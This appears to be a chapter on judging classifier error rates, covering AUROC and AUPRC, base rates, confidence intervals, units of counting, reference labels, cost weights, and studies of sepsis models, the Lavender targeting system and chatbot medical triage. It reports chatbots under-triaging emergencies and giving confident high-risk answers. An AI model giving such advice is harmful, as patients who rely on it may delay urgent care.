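Many researchers prefer the precision-recall curve when true cases are rare. It plots PPV (precision) against sensitivity (recall) at every threshold, and the area under it is called the AUPRC. Unlike AUROC, AUPRC depends on the base rate. A model that scores at random gets an AUPRC equal to the base rate, so 0.24 can be a good result for a rare condition but a poor one for a common condition.

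Dutta and colleagues' results for patients in four categories of triage urgency show how differently the two measures can behave.

| Urgency on arrival | Base rate of sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 18.2% | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Emergent | 5.0% | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Urgent | 1.8% | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Less urgent | 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.04 |

The model works best for the least urgent patients when measured by AUROC, but for the most urgent when measured by AUPRC. Sepsis is easy to distinguish from minor complaints, but it is so rare among the least urgent patients that most alerts would be false. It is harder to identify among the sickest patients, but a larger share of alerts will be correct because many more of these patients have sepsis.

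The best-known argument for precision-recall plots comes from Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They simulated a classifier that finds 500 of 1,000 true cases. With 1,000 non-cases, it raises 160 false alarms, and about 75% of its alarms are right. With 10,000 non-cases, it raises 1,600 false alarms, and only about 25% of its alarms are right. Both results fall at the same point on the ROC curve, so a reader who looks only at that curve won't notice the difference.

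The same problem appeared in a test of real software that searches for a type of gene. On data from a worm's genome, with 111 true cases and 13,444 non-cases, RNAmicro had the best AUROC of the five programs tested, 0.886, but its AUPRC was 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC (0.772) but nearly twice the AUPRC (0.106), because it put more true genes near the top of its list. A biologist who could check only the most promising candidates would have been better off with MiRFinder.

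Richardson and colleagues reply that the ROC curve hides nothing, since anyone who knows the base rate can calculate the PPV from a point on it. For people who care only about the highest-ranked cases, they recommend measuring the area under just the part of the curve where the false-positive rate is low. This answers the mathematical point but doesn't fully answer the practical one, because someone still has to do the calculation and a busy official may not know that it is needed.

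McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, object to the idea that AUPRC is the better way to choose between models whenever true cases are rare. They show that the two areas can be written in similar forms:

AUROC = 1 − average of (false-positive rate)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − base rate) × average of (false-positive rate / share of all cases flagged)

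Both averages use the score of each true case in turn as the threshold. The division in the second formula gives extra weight to false alarms at high thresholds, where the model flags few cases. Correcting a mistake near the top of the model's ranking therefore raises AUPRC the most, while correcting any mistake raises AUROC by the same amount.

Suppose a model ranks ten patients by risk, and the two who have sepsis come second and last. The AUROC is 0.44 and the AUPRC, calculated as the average precision, is 0.35. Moving the second patient to first raises the AUROC to 0.50 and the AUPRC to 0.60. Moving the last patient up one place instead also raises the AUROC to 0.50, but the AUPRC only reaches 0.36. If the hospital is worried about missing patients, it most needs the model to move the patient at the bottom of the list, yet doing so barely raises the AUPRC.

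McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend AUROC when misses are especially harmful, as in cancer screening, or when nobody yet knows how the model will be used. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are the worse mistake and fairness between groups is not a concern, as when choosing a few molecules for costly laboratory tests. They also prove that AUPRC can give more weight to improvements for groups in which the condition is more common. The proof assumes that the group with the lower base rate has an extremely low one, and that the model's probabilities for that group are perfectly accurate. In four real data sets, the effect was mixed where groups had similar base rates and grew as the gap between those rates widened.

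McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is simply better. Of these, 167 cited no source and another 135 cited only papers that had not made the claim. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to choosing metrics, still describes the precision-recall curve as often more informative when classes are imbalanced.

The guide's advice is sound if it refers to the precision-recall curve, but weaker if it refers to the area under it (AUPRC). A curve drawn at the hospital's own base rate lets a manager pick a sensitivity and see what share of alarms will be right. The area averages over thresholds the hospital will never use, and the ranking of models by area can change with the base rate. In the Barrett's contest, a team from the German Cancer Research Center had the highest AUPRC on the full test set, but a University of Tokyo team came first once the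 organisers made cancerous changes as rare as they expected them to be in practice. McDermott and colleagues are right that imbalance alone is no reason to choose a model by AUPRC, but someone still has to check the PPV before relying on the alarms, as Saito and Rehmsmeier rightly argue.

### Test sets with added positive cases

Developers often add true cases to a test set because a random sample of patients may contain too few. At a base rate of 1%, they would need about 10,000 patients to get 100 true cases. Adding cases is a reasonable way to measure sensitivity, but it changes accuracy and PPV. The table shows what would happen if the Epic model kept its Michigan sensitivity of 60% and specificity of 83% and only the mix of patients changed.

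| Share of test cases with sepsis | Accuracy | PPV | Accuracy if it never alerted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71.5% | 78% | 50% |
| 20% | 78.4% | 47% | 80% |
| 4.1% (actual) | 82.1% | 13% | 95.9% |
| 1% | 82.8% | 3% | 99% |

On a balanced test set, the model would easily beat the silent system, and 78% of its alerts would be right, compared with 13% in the actual hospital. Its accuracy would be lower than in the hospital, however, because accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the number of true cases and non-cases. Adding true cases pulls that average towards the sensitivity, which is the lower of the two for this model. For a model with a higher sensitivity than specificity, adding true cases would make both the accuracy and the PPV look better.

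If a developer publishes the sensitivity and specificity, a hospital can put them into the PPV formula from the previous section with its own base rate. If the developer publishes only the PPV and the make-up of the test set, odds will do the job:

real odds that an alarm is right = test odds that an alarm is right × (real base-rate odds / test base-rate odds)

The full test set in the Barrett's contest had 3,232 images with cancerous changes and 23,176 without, so about 12% were true cases. At 90% sensitivity, the winning model had a PPV of 32% on these images. The organisers also drew 1,000 samples with one true case per 100 non-cases, a ratio they considered realistic, to estimate the model's PPV under those conditions.

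In the full test set, the odds of a lesion were 0.139 before an alarm (3,232 / 23,176) and 0.471 after one (0.32 / 0.68), so an alarm multiplied them by about 3.4. At the realistic ratio of 1 to 100, the same multiplier raises the odds to about 0.034, which gives a PPV of 3.3%, close to the median of 3.5% in the organisers' samples. For each lesion it found, the model would raise about two false alarms on the full test set and nearly 28 at the realistic ratio, yet its accuracy would fall only from roughly 75% to 73%. Its AUROC on the full test set was 0.92, the same as the sepsis model's at MetroHealth.

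The correction works only if the added cases resemble the ones doctors will see. Every team in the contest detected the more advanced lesions, but most struggled with the subtle ones. If a developer fills a test set with advanced cancers, the measured sensitivity will overstate how well the system detects early disease, and adjusting the base rate won't fix that.

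## How the number was produced: sample, unit of counting and reference labels

The results of the Barrett's contest depended on which lesions the organisers put in the test set. Any error rate depends on similar choices about which cases to sample, what to count as one case, and whose answer to treat as the truth (the reference label). Two teams that choose differently can publish very different error rates for the same software, even if both calculate correctly.

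### What a sample can rule out

A test covers only some of the cases a system will meet, and another set of cases would have given a slightly different result. If a system gets a share p of n independent cases wrong, a 95% confidence interval for its true error rate is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) / n]

The "95%" in a 95% confidence interval means that if testers repeated the test many times with fresh cases, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true error rate. Bontrup's best triage model got 27.9% of 233 synthetic cases wrong, so its interval runs from 22% to 34%. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases.

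The formula is unreliable when errors are few. The Wilson interval, a slightly longer calculation, works better. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, compared three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. In high-risk situations, ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough, an error called under-triage, in 4 of 50 responses (8%), and Grok 4.1 did so in 11 of 50 (22%). The Wilson intervals are 3% to 19% for ChatGPT and 13% to 35% for Grok. Grok is probably worse at this, but 50 responses are too few to estimate either rate precisely.

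When a system makes no errors in a test, the simple formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%, as though the system could never fail. It makes more sense to ask how high the true failure rate could be before a clean result became surprising. If the rate is p, the chance of n independent successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

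For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Zero failures in n independent trials is therefore still consistent with a true failure rate of about 3/n. An official can multiply that rate by the expected number of uses to estimate how many failures it would produce in practice.

| Trials with no failures | Failure rate still possible | Failures in 1 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 100,000 |
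| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They gave it descriptions of four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. All 128 responses sent the patient to the emergency department. By the 3/n rule, the true miss rate could still be as high as 2.3%. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* cites OpenAI's figure of around 40 million American adults using the tool for health advice each day. If one in 1,000 of them had a textbook emergency, a miss rate of 2.3% would mean about 900 missed emergencies a day, and the test can't rule that out.

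The uncertainty is really larger, because the rule assumes independent trials. The 128 responses came from only eight written cases, or vignettes, since the researchers described each condition once with test results and once without. They ran each vignette 16 times, changing details such as the patient's race and sex. If the chatbot tends to answer all 16 variants in the same way, the test is closer to eight trials than to 128, and zero failures in eight trials leaves room for a failure rate of 31%. (With so few trials 3/n is too rough, so this figure comes from the exact equation.)

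### Four vignettes and 64 emergencies

In the study's main test, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, the result that made the news. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios, again each with and without test results, and ran the resulting 60 vignettes in 16 variants each, which produced 960 responses. The variants changed the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, such as lack of transport.

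The prompt made ChatGPT Health choose one of four options: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the reference labels using clinical guidelines. They accepted two neighbouring options for half of the vignettes and only one for the rest.

Among the vignettes with a single right answer, ChatGPT Health was right 93% of the time when the patient needed a doctor within weeks and 77% when the patient needed one within 24 to 48 hours. It did much worse at the extremes, with 35% for patients who could stay at home and 48% for emergencies. The emergency figure is 31 right answers out of 64. In the other 33, the chatbot told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

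Those 64 responses concern only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gives the results for each vignette. ChatGPT Health missed 13 of the 16 asthma variants with test results and 15 of the 16 without. For DKA, it missed five of the 16 variants with test results and none of the 16 without.

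If the 64 responses were independent, the confidence interval for the miss rate would be 39% to 64%. Responses to the same vignette tend to agree, however, so they contain less information than their number suggests. Statisticians allow for this with a correction:

effective number of cases = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of responses per vignette and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same vignette. The four miss rates imply a ρ of about 0.62, so the 64 responses are equivalent to roughly six independent cases, and the interval widens to 12% to 91%. This estimate of ρ is very rough because it comes from only four vignettes.

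Even the wider interval depends on the false assumption that the four vignettes are a random sample of emergencies. If the researchers had pooled them with the eight textbook vignettes, the miss rate would have been 33 out of 192, or 17%. Neither 52% nor 17% estimates the share of real emergencies that ChatGPT Health misses, because the mix of vignettes doesn't match the mix of real emergencies.

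### Changing the format of the answer

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the 52% also reflects how the original researchers prompted the chatbot. The original researchers told it to reply with a single letter, use only the information in the message, and answer even if it would normally ask a question first. People don't usually consult a chatbot under these restrictions.

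The team gave the same 60 vignettes to six other models, twice each, using only the plainest of the 16 variants. In one format, they used the original prompt word for word. In another, they rewrote the case as a patient might put it, kept all the facts, and let the model answer freely. Two AI judges then assigned each free answer to one of the four options. A third format combined the patient's wording with a demand for a single letter. The table shows how many responses recommended less urgent care than the emergency department. Where it gives a range, the two judges disagreed.

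| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six other models, original prompt | Six other models, patient's wording, free answer | Six other models, patient's wording, single letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4–5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| DKA, with test results | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
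| DKA, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6–9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Miss rate | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The other models' miss rate was 17%, 50% or 21% on the same medical facts. The free answers help explain the 50%. For DKA with symptoms only, the models told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, to see someone that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The scale has no option for "today", so the judges often chose "within 24 to 48 hours". A clinician who reviewed two free answers to the symptoms-only vignettes agreed with that classification but considered the advice appropriate and safe.

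The same clinician disputed the reference label for asthma, questioning whether a patient who can still speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses needs to go to the emergency department. In the version with test results, the patient has a raised carbon dioxide level and a weak peak flow, which Ramaswamy and colleagues regard as signs of impending respiratory failure. The symptoms-only version omits these results but keeps the same label. If a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours were acceptable in both asthma vignettes, only the DKA vignettes would be clear emergencies, and ChatGPT Health would have missed five out of 32, or 16%, instead of 52%. One clinician's dissent doesn't overturn the judgement of three physicians working from guidelines, but the miss rate depends heavily on the asthma label.

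The original study still provides evidence of specific failures. ChatGPT Health repeatedly advised an asthma patient to wait when three physicians thought the patient needed emergency care. Its advice about DKA was also inconsistent. When the vignette included test results, it sent the patient to the emergency department in 11 of 16 variants, although the medical facts were identical in all of them. The format can't fully explain these failures. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 all 16 variants of the symptoms-only asthma vignette with the original prompt, and it recommended the emergency department every time, while ChatGPT Health did so once. But the original study doesn't support the claim that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies.

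The reply shows that measured triage performance can change a great deal with the format, at least for the models tested. It doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because the team didn't test the product, which wasn't available in their region. The models also generated new answers for each format, so the team can't say how much of the change came from different advice and how much from the scoring. The team also dropped an earlier claim that more natural conversation restores performance, which their first experiment, on 17 scenarios written with AI, had suggested. On the original 60 vignettes, accuracy was slightly lower with the patient's wording and free answers (78.7%) than with the original prompt (81.8%).

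### Counting patients or predictions

The ChatGPT Health test had either 64 emergencies or four, depending on what counts as one case. Deciding what counts as a case is harder for a system such as Epic's sepsis model, which rescores the same person every 15 minutes. A tester can count either hospital stays or individual predictions.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did both in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They studied 31,951 stays at the three Boston-area hospitals of Tufts Medicine between August and October 2024. The hospitals ran version 2 of the model without tuning it locally or showing staff the scores. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays.

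For the first analysis, the researchers reduced each stay to one score. If the patient developed sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before the sepsis began; otherwise, it was the highest score of the whole stay. This is the usual method in medical journals, and it gave an AUROC of 0.86. At a threshold of 25, the PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alarms for every true one.

They then assessed the predictions every hour, starting two hours after admission. Each time, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62, and the PPV was 4%, or 24 false alarms for every true one. Finally, they simulated the common hospital practice of muting further alerts after each one, which in their simulation lasted eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance.

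The unit of counting changes the result. Suppose a patient develops sepsis after three days in hospital. Of the 72 hourly predictions before then, 20 are above the alarm threshold, including six of the last eight. Counting by hospital stay gives one true alarm and no errors. Counting by prediction, if alarms are correct only in the last eight hours, gives six true alarms, two misses and 14 false alarms.

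Tuttle and colleagues' main criticism of counting stays is that the tester uses the time sepsis began to choose which scores to evaluate. A nurse looking at an alert doesn't know whether sepsis will begin in six hours, in three days or never. The method also uses an eight-hour window for patients with sepsis but the entire stay for everyone else. They accept that sensitivity and specificity each make sense alone, but argue that an AUROC combining them doesn't correspond to any decision a clinician makes.

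They also argue that the method makes the model look better than it is because patients without sepsis leave sooner and so have less time to trigger a false alarm. Their typical stay was 4.7 hours, long enough for about 19 scores, compared with 32 in an eight-hour window. If the scores were independent random numbers, the highest of 32 would beat the highest of 19 in 32 out of 51 comparisons, giving a worthless model an AUROC of 0.63 instead of 0.50. However, a quarter of the patients without sepsis stayed for more than 30 hours, long enough for about 120 scores. The same calculation for them gives 0.21, so length of stay can bias the comparison against the model as well as in its favour. Both biases are weaker in practice because real scores change slowly.

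Another likely reason for the lower AUROC is that the hourly analysis compares only patients who are in hospital at the same point in their stay, so the later comparisons leave out the easy cases who went home within a few hours. Part of the fall in PPV comes from the base rate. A patient who develops sepsis after several days contributes many hourly checks, but only a few of them come shortly before the sepsis, so sepsis is probably rarer per check than per stay.

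Muting made things worse, the researchers suggest, because patients who eventually develop sepsis often trigger false alarms early on, which then silence the alarms that would have come just before the sepsis. A hospital that mutes alerts to spare its staff may be using a much less effective system than the one it tested.

The model's performance dropped unusually far at Tufts when researchers counted predictions instead of hospital stays. According to Tuttle and colleagues, the four-system study by Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 per hospital stay and 0.75 to 0.85 per prediction, using a 12-hour window. Another study, of a locally tuned version, found 0.89 per stay and 0.84 per prediction. Performance dropped in those studies too, but the model remained useful. The untuned software and the hour-by-hour averaging may explain some of the extra drop at Tufts.

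Tuttle and colleagues acknowledge that counting predictions doesn't suit every purpose. The result depends on the length of the window, and a score that stays above the threshold for six hours counts as several alarms, although a nurse might experience it as one. A hospital that wants to know how many patients with sepsis the model would flag in time should count patients. If it wants to know how often staff will respond to false alerts, it should count the alerts they would see with its own muting rules switched on.

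### Who decides what is true: the Lavender check

In the reported accuracy check of Lavender, the reference label was whether someone was a militant. That is much harder to establish than whether a patient has sepsis, for which a hospital can at least adopt a published definition.

According to Israeli intelligence officers quoted in *‘Lavender’*, the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The army at first used its lists only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected and found that it was 90% accurate at identifying Hamas affiliation. The army then authorised sweeping use of the lists. At its peak, the system marked up to 37,000 people.

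The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In a statement that The Washington Times (2024) quoted on 3 April, it said it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It added that the database was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible to attack, and that analysts must independently verify each target.

Human Rights Watch (2024) describes evidence that the army had at least developed a predictive tool. In a February 2023 presentation, the head of AI at Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence division, described a machine-learning system "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool based on the same technology, but could not document when or where the army used it. The presentation doesn't confirm the accuracy check. The evidence for that check is the testimony of anonymous officers.

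If the officers described the check correctly, the staff sampled only people whom the system had already selected. The 10% error figure therefore covers wrong selections but not misses, and the remaining 90% is an estimate of the PPV.

A sample of marked people cannot show how many militants the system missed, because it excludes everyone the system did not mark. It also does not directly give the false-positive rate. If 3,700 of the 37,000 marked people were wrongly marked in a population of 2.3 million, that rate would be about 0.16%. A promoter of the system could truthfully report the same result as 99.8% specificity.

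The officers didn't give the exact sample size. If it was 300 and the reviewers judged 30 people to be wrongly marked, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is 6.6% to 13.4%. Multiplying by 37,000 gives between about 2,400 and 5,000 people wrongly marked, with a central estimate of 3,700. A larger sample would narrow the range, but the interval accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the threshold stayed the same during the check and that the reviewers' labels were right, and the officers' own accounts cast doubt on both.

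One senior officer said that on days when they ran out of targets, they attacked at a lower threshold. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also notes reports that Unit 8200 adjusted the system to widen its search early in the war. People added by a lower threshold have lower scores, so a larger share of them are likely to be civilians. Suppose, for illustration, that the check covered a list of 20,000 with a PPV of 90%, and that a lower threshold then added 17,000 people, of whom only 60% were militants. The full list would contain 8,800 people marked by mistake, or 24%, but the recorded PPV would still be 90%.

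The same officer said the army also broadened its definition of a Hamas operative, and that the system then began to pick out police officers and civil defence workers. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he didn't consider militants. The check reportedly measured "affiliation with Hamas", which could include such people, but the army's stated target was the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. If 30 of the 270 people counted as correctly marked in the assumed sample had been police or civil defence workers, accuracy under the narrower definition would have been 80%, and the estimate of people wrongly marked would have doubled to 7,400.

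The sources don't say what evidence the reviewers used to decide who was a militant. One officer said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a relative or someone else. If the reviewers looked at the same phone's contacts and movements, they could easily have repeated the mistake and recorded the identification as correct. Checking against an independent source, such as a captured membership list, would have been a stronger test.

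The system's training data couldn't have supplied the missing labels either. According to Human Rights Watch, the tool in the presentation used "positive unlabelled learning", meaning it learned from a group of suspected militants and a much larger group whose status nobody had confirmed. Most people in the larger group were presumably not militants, but some may have been, and without confirmed civilians the army couldn't measure the false-positive rate from that data.

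The 10% is also a share of the people marked, not of the people killed. If a strike killed a correctly identified militant and his family, the check would record no error.

The army could have tested the 90% figure by checking the results of each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, Israeli intelligence carried out bomb damage assessments to find out whether the target had died and how many civilians had been killed. According to officers quoted in *‘Lavender’*, the army dropped these assessments for junior militants marked by AI in order to save time. They said they often didn't know whether the target was dead. By their account, the quick review before a strike checked only that the target was male, so it couldn't replace a damage assessment. Even complete damage assessments would have covered only the people the army attacked, so they couldn't have shown how many militants Lavender had missed.

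## Which errors occur, to whom, and at what cost

An error rate gives misses and false alarms the same weight, so comparing systems by the harm they do requires a separate weight for each. Suppose a hospital decides that missing one critically ill patient is as bad as making 50 unnecessary urgent assessments. If each false alarm counts as one unit of harm, System A from the first section, with no misses and 200 false alarms, does 200 units of harm. System B, with 100 of each, does 100 × 50 + 100 = 5,100 units, although both systems have an error rate of 2%.

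### Expected cost

The average cost per case, or expected cost, is:

expected cost = base rate × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a miss + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity) × cost of a false alarm

This is the error-rate formula with a price on each kind of error. If both prices are 1, it gives the error rate again.

The best threshold also depends on the weight given to each type of error. This table uses the invented triage model from the first section and sets the weight of a false alarm at 1.

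| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | If a miss costs 50 | If a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 90 | 490 | 2,090 | 4,090 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 300 | 500 | 1,300 | 2,300 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1,200 | 1,250 | 1,450 | 1,700 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 avoids 20 misses and adds 210 false alarms, or 10.5 for each miss avoided. Lowering it further to 0.5 adds 60 false alarms for each miss avoided. A threshold of 0.7 therefore does the least harm of the three if a miss is between 10.5 and 60 times as bad as a false alarm. Doctors can agree on that threshold even if some think a miss is 20 times as bad and others think it is 50 times as bad.

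The harm from a miss here is the harm an alarm would have prevented, which may be much less than the full harm of the illness. If a nurse would have noticed the patient's illness anyway, the missing alarm did little harm.

### Net benefit

Some people find it easier to say how likely an illness must be before they would act. Suppose a doctor would order an urgent assessment for any patient with at least a 2% chance of being critically ill. At exactly 2%, the doctor accepts 98 unnecessary assessments to find two critically ill patients, which implies that a miss is as bad as 49 false alarms. In general, if p is the probability at which someone would act, a false alarm costs p/(1 − p) times as much as a miss. Net benefit uses this ratio to subtract false alarms from true ones:

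net benefit = true positives/n − false positives/n × p/(1 − p)

Here n is the number of cases assessed. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, p/(1 − p) is 1/50. System A's net benefit is 0.01 − 0.02/50 = 0.0096, which is as good as finding 96 critically ill patients in every 10,000 with no false alarms. System B's net benefit is −0.0002. A system that never raises an alarm has a net benefit of zero, so the hospital would be better off with no system than with System B.

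Net benefit is above zero only if the PPV is higher than p. Measuring accuracy amounts to setting p at 50%, so a system is more accurate than one that flags nothing only if its PPV is above 50%. The same rule applies when false alarms are the worse error. Even if the reported 90% figure for Lavender was a correct PPV, anyone who thinks that wrongly marking a civilian is more than nine times as bad as failing to mark a militant would judge the list worse than no list.

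A useful system must also do better than flagging everyone. In Michigan, Epic's sepsis model caught 246 of 410 cases and raised about 1,630 false alarms. Using it was better than having no alerts if a missed case was at least 6.6 times as bad as an unnecessary check. But if a missed case was more than about 49 times as bad, checking every patient would have been better still. A hospital that considers a missed case 50 times as bad should therefore look for a lower alert threshold.

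### Calibration

A doctor who would act at a risk of 2% will naturally set the model's threshold at 2%, which treats 49 false alarms as offsetting one true alarm. This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. Suppose the model estimates a 3% risk for each of 1,000 patients, so the hospital assesses them all. If 30 are critically ill, the net gain is 30 − 970/49, equivalent to about ten true alarms with no false ones. If only 15 are critically ill, the result is 15 − 985/49, a net loss of about five. The hospital would have done better not to assess that group, but it could not tell this from the overstated risks.

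AUROC can't reveal poor calibration. If a model overstates every patient's risk by the same factor, the patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. A hospital has to check calibration separately, by grouping patients with similar predicted risks and comparing the average prediction with the share who turned out to be ill. If the two differ, it can adjust the probabilities or choose a threshold from its own counts of true and false alarms. Net benefit calculated from those counts is correct even if the model is badly calibrated, but a poorly chosen threshold will make it lower than it could be.

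### Who should set the weights

Every threshold implies a weighting of misses against false alarms, even if nobody chose it deliberately. A hospital that picks a threshold of 0.9 from the table above is acting as though a miss is at most 10.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If nobody at the hospital chooses a threshold, the vendor chooses it by setting the default.

The official who answers for the authorization decision should set the weights after hearing from the people who would suffer each kind of error, and ideally before seeing the test results. Someone who has seen the results can easily pick weights that favour a preferred product. Ish and colleagues advise choosing the measure before anyone builds the system, because engineers will tune the system to whatever measure they are given. They also recommend retuning the system as users' priorities change.

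The harm from some errors is much easier to estimate than the harm from others. In intelligence work, a false alarm wastes a measurable amount of an analyst's time, but any figure for the harm from a missed report is hard to defend. One approach is to leave that harm unquantified and estimate what share of the useful reports analysts would find in a given amount of reviewing time. Decision-makers can then judge whether finding more reports is worth the extra hours.

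When people dispute the weights, the most useful step is to calculate the ratio at which the better option changes, such as the 10.5 and 60 above. If everyone's estimate falls on the same side of that ratio, they don't need to settle it. If the estimates fall on both sides, more testing won't resolve the dispute, and the official should make the choice openly and record the reasons.

Some people will reject any exchange rate between errors, because adding up costs assumes that a benefit to one person can make up for harm to another. They may believe, for example, that police should never detain an innocent person because of a computer match, however many suspects the software finds. An official who shares part of that concern can set a limit on one kind of error and minimise the expected cost within that limit.

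### Harmful errors in radiology

Giving every miss the same weight is still crude, because two wrong answers of the same kind can do very different amounts of damage. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) wrote or collected 200 multiple-choice radiology questions, a set they call RadSaFE-200. A radiologist marked in advance every wrong option that could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement if a doctor acted on it. The researchers call choosing one of these options a high-risk error.

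They tested 34 large language models under six conditions. In three of them, the models received the question alone, the question with a clinician's notes supporting the right answer, or the question with those notes and a distracting sentence. In the other three, the models received material from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, through a single search, through a multi-step search that produced a report, or in the largest amount they could process. The last column of the table counts high-risk errors the models made with high confidence.

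| Condition | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Confident high-risk errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Clinician's notes | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Notes with a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| Maximum material | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

The paper's title somewhat overstates the divergence. In every condition, between 40% and 47% of the wrong answers were high-risk, so large gains in accuracy also made the models much safer. (The clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote the notes, so a hospital couldn't expect to reach 94% this way.)

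Smaller differences in accuracy were a less reliable guide to risk. The multi-step search was 2.1 percentage points more accurate than the single search, but its rate of high-risk errors was 0.7 points higher. That 0.7-point difference is only one or two questions in 200, too few to prove much. Confident high-risk errors rose more, from 5.7% with the single search to 8.0% with the multi-step search. A hospital that chose between the two by accuracy would have picked the one that more often gave harmful advice with confidence.

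The harmful errors were also concentrated in a few questions. When the models saw only the question, more than half of them made a high-risk error on each of the 15 worst questions. Those 15 questions make up 7.5% of the set but account for about 46% of all high-risk errors in that condition. On one question, about diagnosing a neurological condition in a child, all 34 models were wrong and 33 chose a high-risk answer. A hospital that sees many such cases could have a harmful error rate far above the 12% average. All 15 questions were about diagnosis, so an evaluator could write more diagnostic questions and test models on them separately.

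A doctor can't rely on a model to seem unsure when it is dangerously wrong. Wind and colleagues measured confidence by asking each question repeatedly and checking how often the model chose the same option. With the question alone, average confidence was 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for high-risk errors. With the multi-step search, the figures were 96.8% and 93.0%. These figures measure consistency, not stated probability, so they can't show whether the models are calibrated. But they do show that a rule such as "ignore inconsistent answers" would let most of the harmful ones through. With the question alone, two-thirds of high-risk errors had a confidence of at least 80%.

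### Psychiatric emergencies

Chatbots can also have a high error rate because they are cautious. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave 15 chatbots 112 invented psychiatric cases and had them choose between routine care and an assessment within a week, within 24 to 48 hours, or immediately. The chatbots chose the intended level only 53% of the time, but in 763 of the 786 errors they recommended more urgent care than necessary.

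The other 23 errors were missed emergencies, out of 415 responses to emergency cases (5.5%). In all 23, the chatbot recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, partly because the 415 responses concern only 28 cases. The chatbots often identified that the person was deteriorating badly but assigned a lower level of urgency because there was no active suicidal intent or violence. Their confidence ratings were usually high, including for all 23 missed emergencies, so the ratings would not have helped anyone spot these errors.

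If a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as an overcautious answer, the 23 misses account for 60% of the total harm, although they are only 3% of the errors. That share also depends on the mix of cases, and a quarter of the test cases were emergencies. In a group of 1,000 users with ten emergencies and 990 routine problems, the same chatbots would give about 530 overcautious answers and would miss about one emergency for every two such groups. With the same weights, overcaution would then account for about 95% of the harm.

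That calculation probably exaggerates the harm of overcaution, because about 95% of the errors were off by only one level. Telling someone with a routine problem to see a doctor within a week does far less harm than sending them to an emergency department. Four levels allow 12 kinds of error, and a careful evaluation would estimate the harm of each.

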